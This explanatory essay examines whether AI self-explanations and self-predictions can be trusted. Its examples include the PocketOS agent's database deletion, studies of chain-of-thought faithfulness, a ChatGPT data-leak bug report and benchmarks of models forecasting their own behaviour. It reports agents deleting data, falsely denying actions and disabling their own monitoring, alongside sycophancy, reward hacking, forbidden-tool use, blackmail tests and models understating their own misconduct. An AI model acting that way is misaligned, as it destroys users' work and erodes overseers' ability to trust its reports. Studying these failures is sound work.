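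Some writers were more careful. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation repeated the agent's explanation but advised readers to limit permissions and keep redundant backups. Gizmodo's writer doubted that a chatbot could assign blame accurately, and added that such a forceful confession would raise the worry that the user had made the mistake.

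The pattern continued after PocketOS. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on an agent that deleted 48,000 files, and its headline quoted the agent's apology. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also quoted an agent in its headline, this time blaming "my own carelessness", a cause that no one could confirm by reading the commands.

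### Why a later explanation is new text

When Crane asked his question, the model generated its explanation from the conversation so far, as it would any other answer. The model could see what had happened from the earlier commands and their results, and its training had included many examples of how people explain accidents. But the conversation contained no record of the calculation that had selected the deletion command.

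Some trace of that calculation could still have influenced the reply, because the software often reuses numbers that the model computed while processing earlier text in the same session. But a reader cannot tell whether an explanation drew on such a trace. Unless developers have specifically trained a model to confess, its training may also do little to favour an accurate account of its reasons over a merely plausible one.

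Crane published only one answer, and Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that identical prompts can produce different self-descriptions. If ten fresh attempts from the same point had given different explanations, such as guessing, haste or a misread label, there would have been little reason to prefer the first.

People also explain their actions without knowing the causes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares models' explanations with the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their decisions. For example, someone may give sensible reasons for choosing a product when a subtle cue in the surroundings influenced the choice. In patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, the hemisphere that controls speech would explain actions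 that the other had started, without access to the true cause. The comparison shows that an explanation can be fluent without access to the cause, but not how often a given model's explanations are wrong.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether a model's account of its errors tracks the quality of its judgement. Lee gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer: a man of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. Lee then told each model who had written which answer and asked what had led to its choices.

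The table's accuracy and confidence figures come from sessions with no background to the answers. The last column also includes sessions with other instructions. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
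| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model and also the least accurate and most confident. Its larger number of mistakes can't explain why it was more self-critical than Claude Fable 5, because GPT-4o made nearly as many mistakes as DeepSeek and hardly ever mentioned stereotyping. How much a model criticizes itself seems to be a habit of that particular model. DeepSeek also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

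Only four of the 603 explanations matched Lee's word patterns for blaming the text or the setup, and some of those followed correct answers, so they weren't excusing an error. Yet the setup did matter in at least one case. When Lee introduced the answers as coming from "a community-college biology final", Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%, but none of its explanations matched the patterns for outside blame. The patterns may have missed some, and three short texts can't establish a general rate. Still, comparing sessions with and without the label revealed an influence that counting explanations did not. The PocketOS reply has the same bias, since it blames the agent throughout and never mentions the token's permissions or the missing delay.

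Models can just as easily defend a mistake. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested how language models explain an agent's actions, including 20 that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19, presenting wrong actions as cautious spending or as following a forecast. These are old models and a small sample, and they were explaining another system's choices, not their own. Still, the result suggests that framing matters a lot, with a neutral request to explain an action tending to produce a justification and an angry question after a disaster inviting a confession. Outright denials also occur. In October 2026, OpenAI reported an agent that falsely denied what it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

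### Reasoning generated before the answer

Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the software saves this text, it is a record of what the model wrote before the action, so later questions can't have shaped it. It is still the model's own statement, though, and may leave out what drove the action.

In the PocketOS case, the model's reasoning from before the deletion would have been better evidence than its confession. If the model had generated "this volume belongs to staging, so deleting it is safe" just before the command, that would have supported its claim that it had guessed. Crane's post doesn't include any such reasoning.

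A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, first normally and then with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

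In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Across 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the two studies don't show that models became more faithful.

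Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those citing a professor, and 35.5% of those telling the model it had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation. Another study that Young cites found a larger difference in DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that mentions one influence in its reasoning may therefore omit another.

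These rates depend on the judging method. For the professor hints, Young's main judge, a Claude model, judged that the reasoning relied on the hint in 53.9% of cases. A second method, which first searched for keywords, gave 97.3%. The two can differ when a model mentions the professor but presents its answer as the result of its own calculation.

The higher a model's acknowledgement rate, the more a reader can learn when its reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint affected an answer, and that the model never mentions hints that had no effect. If the model mentions 25% of the hints that do affect its answers, the absence of a mention has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and lowers the chance to 43%. If it mentions 89.9%, the ratio is about 0.1 and the chance falls to 9%. The absence of a mention is therefore useful evidence only if the model usually mentions what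 influenced its answers, and users of coding agents rarely know how often theirs does.

Users often see less than the full reasoning. In a simpler keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. The prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has no need to discuss a professor, so the evidence doesn't establish Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The gap is still a good reason to save the reasoning after an incident and not rely on the agent's closing message.

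A chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model needed it to perform well. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps generating steps long after it has settled on an answer. This is likely on multiple-choice questions with a hint, since the hint supplies the answer at once. An agent that has to notice an error, find a token and assemble a command probably depends more on its written steps, so its reasoning may be a better guide to why it acted than the hint experiments suggest.

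## A ChatGPT data leak report first closed as not reproducible

The main risk in the earlier cases was believing a model too readily, but a company can also dismiss model output that points to a real flaw in its systems. OpenAI appears to have done this in 2026 with a report from Adam Uzonyi, an independent security researcher.

Uzonyi was using ChatGPT for an ordinary purpose when it returned what looked like a stranger's medical data. He reported it through Bugcrowd, the company that hosts OpenAI's bug bounty, and his account appeared there in August. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) attributes this to a failure to separate "tenants", customers who share the same servers.

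### From "not reproducible" to top priority

In his first report, Uzonyi wrote that broken access controls had exposed another user's health data. A reviewer closed it as "Not reproducible", wrote that it contained too little information to repeat the finding, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi insisted in a second report that the data was real, and the reviewers marked that report as a duplicate. In a third, titled "URGENT: Critical Data Breach", he attributed the leak to prompt injection, a trick in which hostile text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, but he now accepts that no injection took place.

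OpenAI later reopened the case. Its reviewer wrote that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". The company rated the report P1, the highest of Bugcrowd's five priority levels, paid Uzonyi $2,000 and marked the issue resolved.

### What the account establishes

Uzonyi contradicts himself on the most important point, what OpenAI confirmed. In the abstract, he writes that OpenAI confirmed the output was authentic data from another user, including health information. Just after the chronology, he writes that OpenAI did not confirm that the data belonged to another user or contained personal or health information. The second version is more credible because it weakens his own case and matches OpenAI's message, which mentions a technical issue but no real person's data. The text still includes a notice that OpenAI has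 not approved publication, so it is probably a draft with later corrections added.

Some of his criticism of the reviewers also goes beyond his evidence. He writes that they "repeatedly" judged the finding non-reproducible, but his chronology lists one such closure and one duplicate. He writes that the evidence did not change between the rejection and the acceptance, but he leaves out the contents of the reports, so readers cannot check whether the third contained more information than the first. OpenAI's broader review may also have drawn on reports from other people.

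| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave Uzonyi unrelated text that appeared sensitive | Established | OpenAI acknowledged it |
| OpenAI's systems had a technical fault, since fixed | Established, on OpenAI's word | Its reviewer's message and the award |
| The text was another user's real data | Inferred by Uzonyi | Its detail and structure |
| OpenAI confirmed the fault by checking its logs | Inferred by Uzonyi, though he states it as fact in one place | The kind of data involved |
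| What caused the fault | Unknown | OpenAI has not published the cause |
| Whether the fault affected other users | Unknown | No published count |

The fix doesn't prove there was a leak, because a technical fault can also make a model invent text. In 2025 another researcher told OpenAI that its speech transcription model seemed to be returning other people's chats, including a detailed financial report on a company in Kazakhstan. OpenAI, which fixed the fault, explained that audio above a certain limit had reached the model as an empty query, so the model had generated text from a random first token. The researcher then noticed that most of the figures in the invented report were perfectly round and didn't match public filings, and withdrew the claim.

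OpenAI's statement about Uzonyi's report could describe a fault of that kind. The P1 rating makes this less likely, since a company has little reason to give its top priority to harmless invented text. A real leak is therefore more likely, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

### Why leaked and invented data look alike

A model generates a copied medical record and an invented one in the same way. If a stranger's file enters its input by mistake, the model can copy the name and diagnosis. Without such a file, it can still produce a plausible name, date of birth and diagnosis in the usual order, because its training text contained many documents with that layout.

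Uzonyi proposes two ways a real file could have reached the model. ChatGPT's servers may cache calculations from earlier text for reuse, and a mix-up could attach one user's cached calculations to another user's request. Document search could also have failed. Many services make uploaded files searchable and label them with their owner's identity, and a search that didn't check the label could return a stranger's file. Uzonyi thinks the output's file-like structure suggests a search failure, but a model can also invent text with that structure.

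In *ChatGPT Generated Unrelated Student Information When Summarizing a PDF*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes a similar case. The user asked ChatGPT to summarise a file, and it returned a student's name, father's name, date of birth and enrolment number, none of which were in the file. The user then gave the same file to Grok, which summarised it correctly. This showed that ChatGPT had made a mistake, but not whether the student existed.

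Finding that the person exists wouldn't settle the question either. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leak personal data* (2026) reports that chatbots have given out real phone numbers and home addresses drawn from old or obscure web pages. Such an answer can harm the person named even if the chatbot keeps users' conversations separate. Unfamiliar conversations in a user's chat history can also come from an account takeover, which is what OpenAI concluded had happened to one ChatGPT user.

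Leaks between users do happen. OpenAI disclosed in March 2023 that a bug might have exposed the payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period, according to IAPP's *OpenAI bug exposed ChatGPT user data* (2023). When a user reports seeing a stranger's data, reviewers therefore can't assume that the model hallucinated it.

### Why repeating the prompt is a poor test

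Reviewers usually test a bug report by following its steps to see whether the problem recurs. That works well if the steps cause the problem, but a mix-up between two users may depend on what the other user was doing at that moment, which the reviewer can't repeat.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how hard such faults are to reproduce. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, though none exposed users' data. With one fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic suspected that this fault also affected Claude Sonnet 4 and removed the code involved from that model, even though its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there.

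Another of these faults initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, a reviewer who sent 20 would have an 85% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The reviewer would need to send about 373 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A reviewer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the fault existed should lower that only to about 46% after 20 normal answers.

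The results were even more misleading because the real requests weren't independent. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. The user could see the problem repeatedly while a reviewer with a different account never saw it.

Reproducing the output would also be ambiguous evidence of a leak. If many new accounts received the same patient's name in answer to the same prompt, the model might have learned the name in training or tend to make it up. A leak from other users' current sessions would be more likely to produce different names.

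### What server records can settle

The company can instead look up the original request in its records and compare the output the server logged with the text on the user's screen. If they differ, the service may have delivered someone else's answer. If they match, an engineer can check whether the stranger's details were in the model's input, for example in a file returned by a search. If they were, the engineer can trace where the file came from and who owned it.

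If the details aren't in the logged input, the engineer can search for them in other users' stored files, since a cache mix-up might not appear in the logged text. A match on something private and distinctive, such as a patient number, would be strong evidence of a leak. If there is no match and the records are complete, the model probably invented the details.

Logs may be incomplete, because a company may have deleted them or never stored the relevant part. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which slowed its investigation. If staff searched patients' files to investigate a privacy complaint, they would see private data, so an automated search that reports only whether there is a match would be better. Outsiders also have to trust the company's account of what it found.

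Two similar reports on the support forum for Cursor, the coding tool used at PocketOS, received different responses. In *Potential leaked user prompts in weird reasoning*, a user reported seeing prompts that seemed to come from strangers but couldn't reproduce the problem. The reply said that "user data is isolated", so the text was most likely a hallucination or something from the user's own project. This reasoning was circular, because the user was asking whether the isolation had failed. The reply to the second report, *Chat responses leaking other user's content?*, also mentioned hallucination but promised that the team would analyse the request logs. Both users had supplied a request identifier, which gave Cursor a starting point for checking its records. The first reply may still have been right about the cause, but it gave no evidence.

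### Detailed output as a reason to check

Uzonyi proposes that companies send reports of exposed personal data to a reviewer with access to the logs before anyone can close them as not reproducible. He would also treat specific, consistent detail, such as names, dates and diagnostic codes, as a reason to check the records. He argues that a model would rarely invent such detail coherently.

That argument is weak. The Kazakh financial report was detailed enough to persuade a security researcher, and the false HTTP/3 report to curl included an invented debugger session. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 reports like Uzonyi's concerns a real leak, and that coherent detail appears in 95% of leaks and 60% of inventions. Coherent detail then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises the chance of a leak from 1% to only about 1.6%.

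The proposal is still sensible, because the decision to check also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the chance of a leak is 1%, a check is worthwhile when missing a real leak would be more than 100 times as bad as spending the effort to check. That could easily be true when the data is medical and the check is a quick log search. Detail also makes the check easier, because an engineer can search for a patient number but not for a vague description of an illness. Less detailed reports shouldn't be excluded, though, since a leaked conversation about someone's divorce might contain no names or numbers.

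Rewarding detail could also attract false reports. Someone hoping for a bounty could ask a chatbot for a convincing patient record, much as people used chatbots to report imaginary flaws in curl. Asking for the request identifier would let the company quickly confirm whether ChatGPT had produced the text. Someone could still prompt ChatGPT to invent the record, but the company could usually tell from the logged prompt.

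An identifier is also safer to keep than the data. In 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules required anyone who came across other people's data to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. A reviewer who asked for proof of impact might therefore be asking for evidence the reporter had already had to delete.

### What vendors' policies exclude

Many AI companies offer no clear way to report such a problem. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model providers did better, with about half mentioning AI vulnerabilities and only 8% lacking a channel. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI vulnerabilities. Cursor's policy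 didn't mention AI, but the company had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

Piao and colleagues also counted how many policies accepted or excluded each type of AI problem. The table shows seven of their categories, with the last column calculated from their counts.

| Type of problem | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
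| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts are small, but companies treat unauthorised access to data very differently from hallucination. A stranger's medical record in a chatbot's answer could be either. Most of these policies would cover it if it came from another user's file and exclude it if the model made it up. A reviewer who can see only the answer has to guess which happened. Assuming hallucination lets the reviewer close the report with the least work, and if that assumption is wrong, the reporter usually can't prove it.

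Rules about reproducibility can have the same effect. Five vendors in the study cited a lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI problems. Uzonyi's first report was closed for that reason, and he infers that the reviewer took the output for a quirk of the model. The messages he describes don't mention hallucination, so his case doesn't show that a rule excluding hallucinations caused the rejection.

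These exclusions save reviewers a lot of useless work. OpenAI's 2024 rules listed getting a model to "pretend to give you answers to secrets" as an example of hallucination. Without such a rule, anyone could ask ChatGPT for a company's passwords and demand a reward for the made-up reply. Security teams already receive many invented bug reports, and engineers can't patch a single false sentence the way they patch a faulty access check. Eight vendors in the study excluded AI problems for lack of demonstrable impact, which is a reasonable objection to a report of an invented password.

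OpenAI's rules made an exception for model output with a "directly verifiable security impact". In principle this covers a real leak, but someone outside the company usually can't verify one. The exception would protect more people if OpenAI's reviewers had to check the records before classifying a report as a hallucination.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate safety bounty. Attacks that use hostile text to take control of another person's AI agent qualify only if they work at least 50% of the time, which makes sense because the programme is meant to find tricks that work reliably. The threshold doesn't apply to cases like Uzonyi's, because OpenAI sends reports of unauthorised data access to its security bounty. It would be a bad test for such cases, since a fault affecting one request in 10,000 would still expose data 100 times in a million requests.

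The public CVE catalogue is unlikely to show how often companies wrongly dismiss such reports. Under the policy OpenAI (2025) published in November, hallucinations don't qualify for a CVE, and the company generally doesn't assign CVEs to faults on its own servers. Even a confirmed leak between ChatGPT users would therefore usually have no entry.

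## Models asked to predict their own behaviour

Logs can show whether a chatbot leaked a patient's file, but not what a model will do in a situation it has not yet met. Developers test models in advance, but tests cover only a small share of the situations users will create, and tests of long tasks with many tools are expensive to build. Asking the model would be much cheaper. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to try "to accurately predict your own behaviors when asked to do so".

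A model's prediction of its own behaviour is easier to check than its explanation of a past action, such as why it deleted a database. Researchers can ask a model how often it would do something, put it in that situation many times, and compare the predicted rate with the observed one. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested predictions this way, using nine behavioural tests, twelve model entries and fifteen ways of making the prediction.

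### How the study scored predictions

The models included six small or mid-sized ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, and three frontier ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each frontier model counted as two entries, one with step-by-step reasoning off and one with it set to low.

Each test measures how often the model shows a behaviour under several conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is one of 57 exam subjects. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in the subject, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is correct. The rate is the share of its correct answers that the model then abandons. Blandfort and Pawar got the model's prediction by describing the situation and asking how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

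They scored the predictions by correlation, which measures whether the predicted rates rise and fall with the measured ones. With *p* for the predicted rate in each condition, *m* for the measured rate, and a bar for the average over all conditions, the formula is

*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²]

The correlation is +1 if the predicted and measured rates lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It ignores the overall level, so predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% for measured rates of 40%, 50% and 60% have a correlation of +1, although each is 30 percentage points too low. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also reported how far predictions were above or below the measured rates. If a model predicted the same rate for every condition, they scored its correlation as zero.

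The measured rates vary somewhat by chance. A model that abandons 5 of 20 correct answers might abandon 3 or 7 of another 20, so even a perfect forecaster would score a correlation below +1. To allow for this, Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements and calculated how closely they agreed, which is called the reliability. Its square root is the noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. With a reliability of 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8, and a forecast with a correlation of +0.24 is at 30% of the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar excluded model-test combinations with a reliability below 0.5.

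A model could also predict its own behaviour fairly well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. The generic control tests for this by asking the model the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the model's answer about itself reflects self-knowledge, that answer should predict its behaviour better than the general answer does.

Blandfort and Pawar used one set of conditions to choose the wording and settings for each method, wrote down what they expected, and then scored a second, held-out set once. Nine of their thirteen expectations held fully and one held partly.

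### Llama's forecast of its own sycophancy

Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions didn't show where it was more likely to give in. For the subject that Blandfort and Pawar use as their example, it also answered 0% when asked about a capable AI assistant rather than itself.

They then showed Llama the exact questions and pushback from the test and asked it for a prediction on each. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its measured rates. The average rate at which the other models abandoned correct answers had a higher correlation, +0.37, even though it included no answers from Llama. A likely reason is that models find many of the same subjects hard and give in more often on questions they can't answer reliably, as Yang and colleagues found with puzzles.

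With only a few dozen subjects, the difference between +0.20 and +0.37 for a single model could be due to chance. The averages over all the models and tests are stronger evidence.

### Which predictions worked best

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour | Median share of noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | +0.04 | 0% |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | +0.16 | 16% |
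| Model asked about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | 23% |
| Outside model given the same rates | +0.28 | 34% |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 | 27% |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | +0.28 | 36% |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact items | +0.35 | 47% |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | 69% |

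A model's direct description of its own behaviour was almost useless for predicting where it would misbehave. Its predictions were better when it saw the exact items, but they were just as good when it was asked about AI agents in general instead of itself. Predictions from the generic question scored 0.04 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The +0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors, so comparing it with +0.24 isn't fair. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's answers separately against its own behaviour and against every other model's. The average correlation was +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with the others'. Models with much self-knowledge would have shown a larger gap.

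Models also had no advantage in interpreting their own past results. Claude Sonnet 4, the outside model in the table, used those results better than the models that produced them, but it may just have been better at the task. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. Predictions had a correlation of +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's.

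Other models' measured behaviour is the strongest predictor, but it has limited practical use because someone must already have run the test on those models. Its predictive strength mainly shows how much of a model's behaviour is common to AI assistants. Asking the same model repeatedly would not help much either, because its answers were highly consistent across attempts.

The clearest failure was in PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent under pressure will use a forbidden tool when a permitted one works equally well. Given only a description, all twelve entries flatly denied in every condition that they would use the forbidden tool. The denial was correct for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and both versions of GPT-5.5, which never used the tool in the held-out conditions. The other nine used it about 42% of the time on average. Since the models that misused the tool gave the same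 answer as those that didn't, the denial had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence of safety.

### Flattering bias

Asking models about themselves did not improve the correlation, but it did shift their estimates. In the six tests of harmful behaviour, the models' estimates for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. When the models were shown the exact test items, the gap was nine points. The bias was reversed in the test of exam knowledge, where a high rate reflects well on the model. There, models given a description estimated their own accuracy to be seven points higher than that of AI agents in general.

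Blandfort and Pawar added this unplanned comparison after seeing the held-out results. But the gap appeared in all six tests of harmful behaviour, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The wording of the question may explain part of it. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was about "you", compared with 49% when it was about AI in general but otherwise the same. "Would you do this?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about a typical assistant invites an estimate of frequency. A developer who reads a policy statement as a forecast will underestimate the risk.

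Models predicted less misconduct when the description made it more obvious. One test offers extra points for an answer the model believes is wrong. Taking the points is a simple form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a scoring system instead of doing the task properly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would take the points 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when the description spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%.

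Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question, which asks about AI in general, because it removes most of the bias. Its answers were 7 points too low on average, compared with 19 points for the models' answers about themselves, but the smaller figure is partly due to large errors in opposite directions cancelling out. In the reward-hacking test, models given a description underestimated their own rate by only two points, while their answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. Ignoring direction, the average error across all nine tests was 27 points for the generic question and 25 for the personal one. The generic question therefore guards well against false reassurance, but its estimates are no more precise.

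### Larger models and extra training

The frontier models were not measurably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two groups on the four tests where all the models' behaviour varied enough. The frontier models' self-reports had an average correlation 0.02 higher (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17). An improvement of 0.17 would be worth having, so the study can't rule out a useful effect of scale. Across all twelve entries, those that scored higher on exam questions also tended to give better self-reports, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

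Switching on reasoning made two of the three frontier models better at predicting their own behaviour from the exact items. It also improved their predictions about AI agents in general, which suggests that reasoning helped them analyse the items rather than learn anything specific to themselves.

Earlier research was more encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict facts about their own answers. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that those models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict it. It also describes models that can state a rule they learned in training, an ability that has helped auditors find hidden behaviour.

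Blandfort and Pawar trained four models in the same way to predict details of their next answer to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on such questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation for its self-reports on the behavioural tests barely changed, going from +0.18 to +0.19. Predicting one answer is evidently a different skill from estimating how often the model gives in over hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes much of what it needs for the first task while processing the prompt, whereas a single prompt doesn't contain a rate over many situations. They did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

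They also trained four models, three of them the same as before, directly on their own measured rates, using questions that a model may tend to answer yes to regardless of content. The models' predictions improved on new questions of the same kind. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between its predicted and actual lean towards yes rose from −0.17 to +0.72. The improvement did not extend consistently to the other behavioural tests.

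Training a model to describe itself also changes how it behaves. The model learns a description of its behaviour before training, which may be out of date by the time training ends. The change in behaviour was small for DeepSeek and Gemma but large for Llama. A developer using this method would have to measure the behaviour again after training, and might have to repeat the process until the description matched the behaviour.

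### Limits of the nine tests

The averages combine very different tests. The table gives the correlation for each test when the model saw the exact test items, alongside the prediction from other models' behaviour.

| Test | Behaviour measured | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Favouring applicants by age, sex or race | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
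| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer for points | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| τ² policy | Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
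| τ² transfer | Passing that customer to a human | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

The last four are agentic tests, in which the model acts over many steps. For these, the "exact items" showed only the opening state, not what a customer would say later or how the pressure would build, so a poor forecast might reflect how hard it is to predict a long interaction. Leaving these four tests out raises the average correlation to +0.31 for models' forecasts about themselves and +0.37 for their forecasts about AI in general, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the agentic tests.

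In some of the other tests there was little for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour / noise ceiling)²

The share was only about 4% for exam knowledge, because the same subjects are hard for different models, and about 10% for reward hacking. Failure to beat the generic control on those tests is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. The share was much larger for DiscrimEval and the two τ² tests, so they are better suited to detecting self-knowledge.

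On both τ² tests, the models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour better than the generic control did, by 0.20 each time. This could be a sign of self-knowledge, but each model had only seven held-out conditions per test. Self-knowledge also cannot explain why other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did (+0.24 and +0.21). On DiscrimEval, the personal and generic questions predicted behaviour equally well.

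The best evidence for some self-knowledge is that a model's forecasts from the exact items still added a little information after allowing for other models' behaviour, with a correlation of +0.12. However, a model could make such forecasts by reading the items carefully, without any self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar checked by comparing each model's answer about itself with its answer about AI in general. If the difference reflected self-knowledge, it should have been larger where the model's behaviour was further from the average of the others, but they found no such pattern.

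The generic control has a weakness too, because a model asked about AI in general may imagine its own response. In one check, models shown the exam questions predicted how another named model would score, and their predictions matched their own results better than the named model's. A model can therefore reveal something about itself by working through a question, even when asked to predict another model's score. This is a reason to show a model the exact items, but not a reason to trust its descriptions of itself.

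The results may also be out of date. The researchers ran the models between June and August 2026, using low-effort reasoning at most, and developers have since released stronger models. Two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, took no harmful action in any of the 24 agentic misalignment conditions, so there was no harmful behaviour for them to predict. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models would behave as well in real use or had recognised that they were being tested.

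### Questionnaire answers from 25 models

Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested whether a model can predict the situations in which it will misbehave. Someone choosing between models instead needs to know whether a model that describes itself as cautious is more cautious than its competitors.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with models from 17 developers. Earlier studies had mostly given models personality questionnaires written for people, so any mismatch between the models' answers and their behaviour might have come from unsuitable questions. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to each model 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and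 verbosity.

Contreras measured behaviour by giving the models 20 ordinary prompts five times each, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the five traits, and three AI models rated all of them. The human and AI ratings of the 25 models correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models had real differences that a questionnaire could detect. The models' own questionnaire answers correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average.

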